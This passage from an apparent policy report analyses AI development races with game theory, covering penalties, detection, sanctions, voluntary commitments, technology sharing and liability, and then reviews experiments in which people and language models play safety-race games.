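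Hubs matter because their choices spread to their neighbours, which then changes the hubs' own earnings. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5 and *s* = 1.5, R is 0.5, T is 0.75, P is 0.38 and S is close to 0. A safe hub with 40 rivals, only four of them safe, earns 2 in total, from its races against those four. An unsafe neighbour with two links can earn at most 1.5, so it is likely to copy the hub, even though being unsafe has a higher payoff in each race. As more neighbours become safe, the hub's earnings can rise to 20. An unsafe hub can earn 30 while its neighbours are safe, but its earnings fall to 15 once they copy it.

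This advantage comes from adding up payoffs across races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the results were roughly the same as on the grids. In the example, the safe hub with four safe neighbours would then score 0.05, and nobody would have a reason to copy it.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested the effect of committing some developers to safety, whatever they earn. In short races, committing the best-connected developers sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest, and adding moderately connected ones brought smaller gains. When every developer raced every other, committing 10% of them had very little effect. In long races, the best-connected developers tended to be unsafe, but committing just the most connected one was usually enough to make the whole population safe. The researchers count this as a drawback when the risk of a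 setback is low, because the developers would have earned more by being unsafe. Their measure of welfare, like Han and colleagues', leaves out harm to the public.

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers, and that greater diversity in the network could reduce the need for regulation. The first suggestion is more convincing. A hub in their model with 40 rivals can win 40 separate prizes, which might describe a large company selling AI products in many markets. In a contest for a single prize such as AGI, a developer with more rivals has no more prizes to win, and a safe hub would lose to one unsafe rival just as any other safe developer would. The hub's example would also spread only if smaller companies copied its safety practices because it was rich, but its wealth might come mainly from its size.

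## Which changes to the payoffs would make safety an equilibrium?

A penalty on unsafe development lowers T and P by the same amount and leaves R and S unchanged. If the penalty is larger than T − R, mutual safety is an equilibrium, because a developer with a safe rival loses by switching to unsafe. If it is also larger than P − S, safe is dominant, because a developer does better by being safe even when its rival is unsafe. In Abraham and colleagues' model with a shared cost of 10, the two thresholds are 6 and 16:

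| Penalty | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66, 60, 50, 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 56, 60, 40, 34 | Stag hunt |
| 20 | 46, 60, 30, 34 | Harmony |

With a penalty of 10, a country still has to be 60% sure that its rival will be safe before safe development is the better choice. Safe development becomes risk-dominant at 11, halfway between the thresholds, and above 16 it is better whatever the rival does. If the penalty leads both countries to develop safely, neither pays it, and each gets 60 instead of 50. A subsidy for safe development has the same thresholds, since it raises R and S instead of lowering T and P, but someone has to keep paying it to both countries.

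The fine must be larger if the regulator often misses unsafe work. If it catches only one in four unsafe developers, the fine must exceed 24 to make mutual safety an equilibrium and 64 to make safe dominant. False accusations raise the required fine further, because a fine deters only to the extent that unsafe developers expect to pay more than safe ones. If the regulator catches half of unsafe developers but also fines 10% of safe ones, the fine must exceed 40 to make safe dominant. If it instead fines 30% of safe developers, the fine must exceed 80, and a safe developer expects to pay at least 24. That leaves the safe developer with at most 36, less than the 50 it would get in a race without regulation.

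Both countries also have to face the penalty. If only one fines its own developers, a fine of 10 achieves nothing, because the other country is still unsafe and the first gets 40 by being unsafe too but 34 by being safe. A fine of 20 makes the first country safe, but it then gets 34 while its rival gets 66. This is the usual objection to regulating AI in one country, and it is correct in a prisoner's dilemma.

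### The chance of discovery

In Han and colleagues' race, customers impose the penalty. A developer caught being unsafe loses that round's income, and a rival that isn't caught gets the whole market. Let *d* be the chance that an unsafe developer is caught. With a market worth 4, a safety cost of 1, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and no setback risk, the payoffs for one round are R = 1, T = 2.4(1 − *d*), P = 2(1 − *d*²) and S = 0.6 + 2.4*d*.

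The single-round thresholds are this report's own calculations from those payoffs. S becomes greater than P when *d* reaches about 0.43, and R becomes greater than T when *d* reaches about 0.58.

| Chance of discovery | T, R, P, S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.92, 1, 1.92, 1.08 | Unsafe is dominant |
| 0.50 | 1.20, 1, 1.50, 1.80 | The best reply is the opposite of the rival's choice |
| 0.65 | 0.84, 1, 1.16, 2.16 | Safe is dominant, but both would earn more if both were unsafe |
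| 0.80 | 0.48, 1, 0.72, 2.52 | Safe is dominant, and both earn more than if both were unsafe |

Between 0.43 and 0.58, one developer is safe and the other unsafe, as in chicken, except that here the safe developer earns more. At 0.50, the safe developer earns 1.8, because half the time it gets all of its rival's customers. The unsafe developer earns 1.2 but has no reason to switch, because two safe developers would split the market and earn 1 each.

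From 0.58 to about 0.71, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which safety takes the role of defection. Each developer chooses safety to protect itself, although both would earn more if neither paid for safety and each occasionally lost a round's income. This outcome is worse only for the developers, and customers and bystanders may much prefer it.

The middle range depends on whether customers who learn of unsafe work switch to the safe developer. If they simply stop buying, the safe developer gains nothing from its rival's exposure, so S stays at 0.6 and P becomes 2(1 − *d*). Mutual safety is still an equilibrium when *d* is above 0.58, but safe is dominant only above 0.70, and between those values the game is a stag hunt. A market in which buyers readily switch to a safer product therefore reduces the need for developers to trust each other. It also gives safe developers a reason to look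 for their rivals' shortcuts and publicise them.

None of this has much effect in a short race for a large prize. An unsafe developer that averages 152.4 a round against a safe rival gets 150 of that from the prize, so even certain discovery in every round would lower its average by only 2.4. Han and colleagues also consider a harsher rule, under which a developer loses its income in every round after it is discovered. They find that this rule makes no difference in a short race and has the same effect as certain discovery in a long one.

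In a short race, a penalty matters only if it threatens the prize. Suppose a regulator has one chance to detect an unsafe developer and disqualifies any it catches, so that a safe rival wins instead. In the earlier example with a setback risk of 0.5, T was 0.75, R was 0.50, P was 0.38 and S was close to 0. A one in three chance of disqualification lowers T to R and makes P and S equal, so any higher chance makes safe dominant. A regulator with modest powers of detection could therefore end this prisoner's dilemma, provided it could stop a disqualified developer from using what it had built.

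### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Two rival states have no regulator over them, and companies may know more about each other's work than any official does. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets developers punish or reward each other. It keeps the same race and adds two kinds of developer, both always safe. A sanctioner slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. A rewarder speeds up a rival that was safe, by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

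Sanctions work even when they hurt the sanctioner as much as its target. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, imitation favours safe developers who don't sanction only above a setback risk of 0.78. If each sanction takes 1 off both developers' speeds, the sanctioner stops and its rival continues at 0.5, but the threshold falls to 0.60. (This figure follows the paper's derivation, which divides by the number of rounds; the printed condition multiplies by it.) If the sanction takes off 1.5, both developers stop permanently and the threshold falls to 0.33. Two safe developers start to do better than two unsafe ones at that same risk, so the dilemma zone disappears.

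The sanctioner can accept this because it was going to lose the prize anyway. Stopping the race lowers its payoff only from 0.6 a round to −1, while its rival loses almost everything. In most experiments and models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment helps only if it lowers the punisher's payoff much less than the target's.

The case for the milder sanction is less convincing. The unsafe developer still wins but takes about 198 rounds instead of 67, which lowers its payoff per round because Han and colleagues divide the prize by the number of rounds. If developers care about their final total instead, slowing both equally changes very little, so a sanction has to stop the unsafe developer or let the safe one overtake it.

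A sanction that slows the rival a lot and the sanctioner only a little lets the safe developer overtake, but it can leave both developers worse off. Suppose it takes 1 off the rival's speed and 0.3 off the sanctioner's, so that the sanctioner moves at 0.7 and an unsafe rival at 0.5. With a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a setback risk of only 10%, the sanctioner averages about 72 a round and the rival about 2. Two unsafe developers would average 69 each, and two sanctioners 51 each. Sanctioning is the better choice against either opponent, so both developers end up with 51 when they could have had 69. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. As with their innovation zone, this judgment is based only on the developers' earnings, and enough harm to outsiders would reverse it.

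Rewards avoid this problem, but rewarding is hard to sustain. A reward adds *a* to the recipient's speed and subtracts *k* from the giver's. Imitation favours rewarders over unsafe developers when the setback risk exceeds 1 − (1 + *a* − *k*)/(3*s*), where *s* is the unsafe speed. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, *a* is 3 and *k* is 1.5, which lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. Two rewarders then move at 2.5 each, faster than an unsafe developer, which is a lot to expect from sharing knowledge and staff.

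The larger difficulty is that a safe developer can accept help without giving any. In the same example, such a developer moves at a speed of 4 and wins the whole prize against a rewarder, so helping is also a dilemma. The population tends to cycle as rewarders displace unsafe developers, safe developers who give nothing displace rewarders, and unsafe developers displace those safe developers. Rewarders are rare at any one time but keep bringing the population back to safety. When the setback risk is low, the same cycle returns the population to unsafe development, so rewards do not over-regulate.

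Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer tool when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that sanctions are stronger when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products. This seems right as a comparison of the two mistakes in their model. But their payoffs leave out the possibility that AI causes a disaster far worse than losing one's earnings. Someone who gave that possibility much weight would accept considerable over-regulation to avoid such a disaster.

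### Commitments that developers choose to make

Someone has to know beforehand whether the risk is high enough to justify penalising every unsafe developer. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, leave that judgement to the developers. Before a race between two developers, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. A developer that commits and then works unsafely faces a sanction, either from its rival or from an outside institution, but one that openly refuses to commit faces no sanction for working unsafely.

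The RAND payoffs show why this helps. Suppose signatories are safe only if the other country signs too, and let *f* be the penalty for breaking the agreement. Leaving out the cost of making the agreement, each country gets:

| | Rival signs and complies | Rival signs and cheats | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign and comply** | 60 | 34 | 50 |
| **Sign and cheat** | 66 − *f* | 50 − *f* | 50 |
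| **Stay out** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A country willing to be safe no longer risks 34 against a rival that openly refuses, because it sees the refusal and responds. It can be hurt only by a rival that signs and then cheats. The thresholds for the penalty are still 6 and 16, but the penalty applies only to countries that chose to accept it. If the penalty is above 6, neither country has a reason to cheat when the other complies. If it is above 16, cheating never gives a higher payoff than complying, so neither country has to fear that the other will sign and then cheat, and both can gain by signing.

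If both developers do better when both are unsafe, they don't sign the voluntary safety agreement. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.2, two unsafe developers get 0.60 each and two safe ones get 0.50, so an agreement would leave both worse off. A general penalty could force them to be safe anyway, which the voluntary scheme avoids. Han and colleagues find that commitments backed by sanctions avoid over-regulation in this range and produce more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone.

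Signatories can still free-ride by keeping their word but leaving others to punish cheats, since punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. Having an outside institution do the punishing removes this problem, and Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations for the role. In their model, developers can also claim to be safe purely to exploit those who insist on an agreement, so without any sanction the scheme would mostly reward lying.

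Because developers are free to refuse, they sign only when it serves them. Voluntary commitments therefore work well for a prisoner's dilemma between developers, but neither developer will sign in a deadlock, where haste benefits both of them but hurts the public more. A commitment that requires everyone's consent is also fragile in a larger group, since a single refusal releases all the others.

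### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager consider a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, rather than threatening it, if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building a bomb. When nuclear weapons were new, observers expected dozens of countries to have them within a couple of decades. By Stafford and Trager's count, about 40 countries could build them and only nine have them. They accept that protection by nuclear-armed allies also contributed, but think civilian assistance helped to persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons.

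Sharing technology with the laggard is a more reliable way to keep it out of the race than paying it. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, will refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep the deal. Sharing also avoids duplicate research and gives the laggard technology that the leader has already tested.

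An agreement between the leader and a laggard requires a suitable gap between them. When ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are worth more and the stakes of finishing first are high, a laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to offer anything. Stafford and Trager find that agreements can survive imperfect monitoring by either side, although their model doesn't include spending on safety.

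The RAND model gives a rough idea of how much of its prize the winner would have to share with the loser. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If the winner transfers 20, these become 80 and 40, and the gain from haste falls from 16 to 8. With a shared cost of 10, T drops to 58 and S rises to 42, while R and P stay at 60 and 50. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without punishing anyone, although a country would have to be 80% sure that its rival would choose safe before doing so itself. Any transfer above 15 is enough to produce a stag hunt, and one above 27.5 makes safe risk-dominant.

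The shared technology could strengthen a rival that later breaks the agreement. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the worry that civilian nuclear assistance helped to spread weapons technology. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a civilian system is harder to distinguish from a dangerous one than a power station is from a bomb. Their argument also depends on the laggard remaining able to race, so the arrangement can't remove the danger of a breach without removing the leader's reason to comply.

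### Why a stag hunt needs assurance

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses that an agreement in a stag hunt needs verification more than enforcement. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 25, mutual safety is an equilibrium even without a penalty, but each country needs to be 64% confident that the other will be safe before choosing safety itself.

Verification can supply that confidence even when it is imperfect. Suppose an inspector approves a safe rival 90% of the time and mistakenly approves an unsafe one 20% of the time. A country that began with even odds becomes 82% sure that its rival is safe after the rival passes inspection, which is more than enough. Even a country that started at 29% would choose to be safe after a good report. In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared cost of 10, the same report wouldn't change the country's choice, because even if it were certain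 that its rival was safe, it would get 66 from being unsafe and 60 from being safe. In chicken, the report would do harm, because a developer that knows its rival will be safe prefers to be unsafe.

For an audit to reassure a rival, the rival has to see the result before it makes its own choice. A confidential report to a government can support a fine, but competitors learn nothing from it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Whether this changes what the companies expect of each other depends on how much the auditors disclose. It would reassure a foreign government even less, because that government has no particular reason to trust auditors who answer to Washington.

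Guaranteed compensation for being the only safe developer can also provide assurance. If an outside party promised to pay 7 to any country that was safe while its rival wasn't, S would rise from 19 to 26 and the required trust would fall from 64% to 50%. Nobody would collect the money if both were safe. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a guarantee can't make mutual safety an equilibrium, because it leaves T above R. If the payment exceeded 16, the game would become chicken, with one country developing unsafely and the other collecting compensation.

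Small penalties also help in a stag hunt. When the shared cost is 25, each point of penalty lowers the required trust by four percentage points, so a penalty of 3.5 is enough to make safe risk-dominant. Penalties help mainly by making each country more confident that the other will choose safe, so a penalty loses much of its effect if the rival doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it.

This also changes the case for regulating at home first. Suppose one country imposes a penalty of 20 on its own developers, and its rival can see that the law works. The first country will then choose safety whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage by being unsafe, but with a shared cost of 25 it gets 60 from being safe and only 51 from being unsafe, so it chooses safety too. A strict domestic law can therefore bring about mutual safety without a treaty, if the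 danger is great enough and foreign observers can confirm that the law binds. People often disagree about whether one country should regulate alone because they disagree about which of these two games the countries are in.

### Liability

Under liability, courts make developers pay for harm to outsiders, which their payoffs would otherwise leave out. The expected penalty is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage and by the share of the damage that victims recover.

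Suppose two companies face the payoffs 66, 60, 50 and 34, and unsafe development brings a 10% chance of an accident that does 200 of damage to outsiders. If victims always recover all their losses, an unsafe company expects to pay 20, which is above both thresholds, so safe is dominant. If they recover half, it expects to pay 10, and the game is a stag hunt. If the company can pay no more than 50 before it goes bankrupt, it expects to pay at most 5, and the prisoner's dilemma remains. Liability for a very large accident may therefore deter a company less than the size of the damage suggests, unless the law requires companies to hold insurance or reserves.

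Liability rules differ in whether a careful developer has to pay for an accident. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care" (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Under such a rule, only the unsafe company in the example would pay. Under strict liability, which applies even to careful developers, a safe company with a 1% chance of the same accident would expect to pay 2, so the difference between the two choices would shrink from 20 to 18. The advantage of strict liability is that courts don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where standards are still changing.

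Liability has been among the most contested parts of AI legislation. State bills turned towards transparency after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with especially controversial liability provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Liability has since returned at the federal level, where Democratic representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026).

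The SAFE AI Act goes further by combining liability with several other changes in this section. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and allow the government to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill had become a discussion draft by December 4, but it is not law, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

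Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would add liability for developers whose models take unintended actions against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, even internal, which should raise the chance of discovering unsafe work. The government could also limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. In the RAND model, such a limit reduces the head start a country can gain through haste. If a safe country's chance of beating an unsafe one rose from 30% to 40%, the gain from haste would fall from 16 to 8, and a shared cost of 10 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

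Each of these provisions needs people who can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, observes that mandatory assessment is binding only to the extent that the government's testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It describes liability for severe harms as the part that would give the other obligations consequences, but also as the hardest to turn into a workable standard.

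The draft's timetable is a more immediate weakness. The power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of three years, there would be a 39% chance that it arrived before those measures took effect. The delay also gives developers that expect penalties a reason to do their riskiest work before the penalties begin.

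Liability is least useful against the largest disasters. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. In the earlier example of Tan's race, leading was worth 70 more than following, however large the shared catastrophe. Liability could remove that advantage if only the leader had to pay. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a payment of 350 would lower the leader's expected payoff by 70. But by the time the payment was due, both players would already have lost 600, and there might be no court left to order it and nobody to receive it. For harms on that scale, the penalty has to come before the accident, through fines for skipping precautions or the power to stop a model before its developer deploys it.

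## How do people and language models play these games?

A payoff matrix shows what a developer would gain from each choice, but not whether anyone would choose accordingly. Researchers have begun to test this by having people and language models play the games.

### People in a two-player race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Each ran an imaginary company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE, then saw what the other had done, who was ahead and how much risk each had built up. As already described, the race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, unsafe companies progressed faster, and whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2.

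Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk was highest for players who were unsafe in every round, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Over the whole race, R is 59 and S is 5.4, while T is 121.6 and P is 68 before the setback risk. Including that risk gives each group a different matrix:

| Maximum setback risk | T, R, P, S | Game | Trust needed to be safe | Unsafe choices |
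|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4, 59, 61.2, 5.4 | Deadlock | None is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6, 59, 27.2, 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2, 59, 6.8, 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The 60% and 90% groups both fall between the thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921, so both played a stag hunt. In the 60% group, being safe is the better choice only if a player is fairly confident that its rival will be safe too, while in the 90% group even a small chance of that is enough.

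The matrix allows only two plans. If a rival can also be unsafe in the first round and then copy the other player, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium, because that one unsafe round wins the rival the whole prize at little risk. With copying strategies, the equilibria at 10% and 60% are unsafe, while at 90% the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy each other. Both versions of the theory therefore give people much more reason to be safe at 90% than at 60%.

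#### The predictions the researchers registered

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. One was that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. But from the second round on, both groups were unsafe about 56% of the time, and the 90% group was less safe by under one percentage point.

This was a serious mistake for the 90% group. If 44% of rivals were always safe and the rest always unsafe, which roughly matches the overall rate, a player who is always safe would expect 29 points in either group, while a player who is always unsafe would expect 37 points in the 60% group but only 9 in the 90% group.

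The other prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they played unsafely. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points. Their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group was unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly different from the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the researchers ran the groups at different times, and the participants came from different places: 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble, and allows for paired players' influence on each other.

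#### What the researchers found afterwards

The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people responded to their rivals' moves. A player with a 50% chance of choosing the unsafe move after a rival played safe would have about a 70% chance after a rival played unsafe. People who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

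Some of this apparent copying may come from pairs who were unsafe from start to finish. In a second analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafety, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. But two players who copy each other's unsafe moves also become an unsafe pair, so this analysis may remove some real copying. People probably reciprocate, as they do in other repeated games, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

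The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had just been safe against a safe rival, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe. If players who were level did so half the time, players a full step behind would do so about 57% of the time. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant without first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. When the researchers estimated a single effect of race position for everyone, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. That may be because people get ahead by being unsafe, so more of the leaders are people who would be unsafe anyway.

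Fear of falling behind would also have been a poor reason to choose unsafe in the 90% group, because a player who came second faced no risk. Suppose two players have both been unsafe for eight rounds and the ninth is the last. Another unsafe choice keeps the race tied and is worth 6.8 points on average. A safe choice loses the race but leaves the player with 16.6 points. If the maximum risk were 60%, another unsafe choice would be worth 27.2 points on average, so staying tied would make sense. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when a winner's disaster also hurts the loser, as it does in the RAND model and in Papenhausen's.

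#### Could people have learned to play better?

Domingos and Han compared the results with a model in which players copy those who earn more. When players almost always copy a higher earner, the model predicts that 99% of choices will be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. To get close to the real figures, Domingos and Han had to make earnings influence copying much less. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees someone earning 50 points more copies them 62% of the time, compared with 50% if earnings made no difference.

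In fairness to the theory, each participant played only one race and never saw how others had done, so they couldn't imitate successful players. People who played twenty races at a maximum risk of 90% might well learn to be safe. But a race to build AGI may happen only once, so its developers may not get that practice either.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, which appeared a month later, compares these participants with seven language models playing the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

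For five of the models, the paper also breaks down the unsafe choices by maximum setback risk, with ten races at each level:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Prediction with strong copying | 99% | 98% | 2% |

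The Gemini models respond to risk in the direction the theory predicts, though much less sharply. The two OpenAI models hardly respond. GPT-5-nano mostly plays safe even at 10% risk, where unsafe is the dominant strategy and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones.

Claude Opus 5 comes closest to the pattern that earns the most when both players follow the same plan. It was unsafe in nearly every choice at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, and its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was mostly safe at 60% too. In the payoff matrix, two unsafe players get 61.2 each at 10% risk and two safe players get 59 each, while at 60% and 90% two safe players do far better. Both sides of these races behaved the same way, so the races don't show what Opus 5 would do against a rival who opened with an unsafe round.

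GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but it reached that average differently. When the researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied far more among themselves: their race histories covered all eleven of the common patterns the researchers identified, while those from Claude Opus 5 covered two.

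Instructions about attitude to risk could change the models' choices much more than the setback risk did. The researchers described each company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The increase was 98 points for GPT-5.4-nano, whereas raising the maximum setback risk from 10% to 90% had changed its share of unsafe choices by only one point. A company that lets a model make such choices may therefore influence them more by how it describes its attitude to risk than by what it says about the risk itself.

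The paper also tests the two OpenAI models in groups of three, four and five. In theory, each extra rival makes safety harder to sustain, but neither model became steadily less safe as groups grew. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The round payoffs also changed with group size, so this is only a rough test of the effect of group size.

#### Did the models understand the race?

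A model can give a sensible-looking answer without having worked out the payoffs of its choices. To check for this, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always read a single round's payoff correctly. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Showing it the result from a calculator raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%.

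Qwen2.5-7B wasn't among the seven models compared with people, and it is older and weaker than they are, so its mistakes aren't evidence that Claude Opus 5 can't do the arithmetic. But they show that a player can know the rules of a race and still play it badly. People in the 90% group might have missed out on so many points for a similar reason.

The small model also played no better when the researchers gave it a card showing how each combination of choices would affect its payoff, progress and risk in the current round. Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance, while average earnings stayed at about 42 points. The card covers only one round, and within a single round the unsafe choice always has the higher payoff. Seeing the immediate payoffs more clearly than the accumulating risk may draw a decision-maker towards the wrong choice.

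The wording also mattered. The researchers told the same race as eight different stories and replaced SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed the model's choices, in one case by 34 percentage points over the whole race, but only when P meant safe. The model also failed a comprehension test on these versions, so its choices there are evidence of its sensitivity to words but show very little about its attitude to risk.

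### Dilemmas told as stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) test models on a much wider range of games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from a public catalogue of about 1,600 AI risks and used a language model to pick out those that involve several parties and turn them into short scenarios. After filtering, they had 1,535 scenarios, each built on one of six two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the head of machine learning at an AI company must decide whether to finish alignment work or rush to release, while a competitor faces the same decision.

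Fifteen models read each scenario from both players' sides and chose an action for each player, without communication between the two. A model succeeded if its pair of choices produced the highest total payoff. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken, the benchmark has a game with no conflict of interest and two games in which the players need to choose the same option. Both options are equally good in one of these, while in the other, called battle of the sexes, each player prefers a different option.

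| Game | Scenarios | Highest total payoff | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 32% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 13% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 76% |
| Matching, equally good options | 180 | 80% | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 49% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the models reached the best total outcome 61% of the time, but results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, in 2%.

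Models cooperated more often in chicken than in the stag hunt, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt and not in chicken. One explanation is that they try to avoid the worst outcome. With the sample payoffs from the first section, a safe player in chicken gets at least 4, while an unsafe one might get 2. In the stag hunt, a safe player might get 0, while an unsafe one gets at least 2. A cautious player would therefore cooperate in chicken but not in the stag hunt. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned preventing a catastrophe most often in chicken, which fits this explanation.

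These scores come from models playing against themselves. Because no model knew whom it was facing, Cobben and colleagues could also pair the answers of different models. Mixed pairs did worse on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation 44 percentage points less often with other models than with itself. Its willingness to be the only safe player would help it among similar models but hurt it among models like Grok 4.1 Fast.

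#### The same payoffs without the story

When Cobben and colleagues replaced the stories with bare payoffs and labelled the choices A and B, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappeared. Both sides defected in 91% of games on average. Claude 4.5 Opus went from cooperating in 98% of the scenarios to defecting in nearly all of them. Adding the payoffs to the stories reduced cooperation by less, and had no effect on some models. In chicken, removing the story made little difference on average.

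*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with six recent models. In one-shot social dilemmas stated as payoffs, all six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned step by step before answering. So modern models can recognise a dominant choice, and they generally take it when given only the payoffs.

A story may change how a model plays by adding considerations that are missing from the payoffs. The scenario about rushing an AI system to release mentions failures that could harm the public, and a model giving advice may care about that harm or about the rival. Suppose a developer with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0 cares as much about its rival's payoff as its own. It then values mutual safety at 12, one safe and one unsafe developer at 8, and mutual unsafety at 4, so safe development is dominant. A cooperative model may be playing this second game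 correctly, in which case the mistake was to predict its behaviour from the original payoffs.

### Messages, contracts and mediators

Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models about five arrangements that might help the two sides cooperate. All five raised the share of best total outcomes from a baseline of 62%. A contract added only 3 percentage points, while advice from a trusted mediator added 31.

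The weak result for contracts makes sense given their terms. Each model read that the other side had signed a binding agreement to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, that removes the danger of being the only safe developer but leaves the temptation to be the only unsafe one. In chicken, it makes matters worse, because the best reply to a safe rival is to be unsafe. Many models chose to be unsafe after reading that the other side would be safe, and the rate of mutual disaster rose from 6% to 38%. A non-binding message from the rival raised it to 26%. This is the benchmark's clearest example of an intervention going wrong in the way the payoff matrix predicts.

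Game theory does less to explain the mediator's success. The mediator recommended the cooperative choice to each side, without changing any payoffs or punishing anyone. The models usually followed its advice, even in prisoner's dilemmas, where ignoring it would have given them a higher payoff. This may be better evidence of how readily models take advice than of how they would behave under a real agreement.

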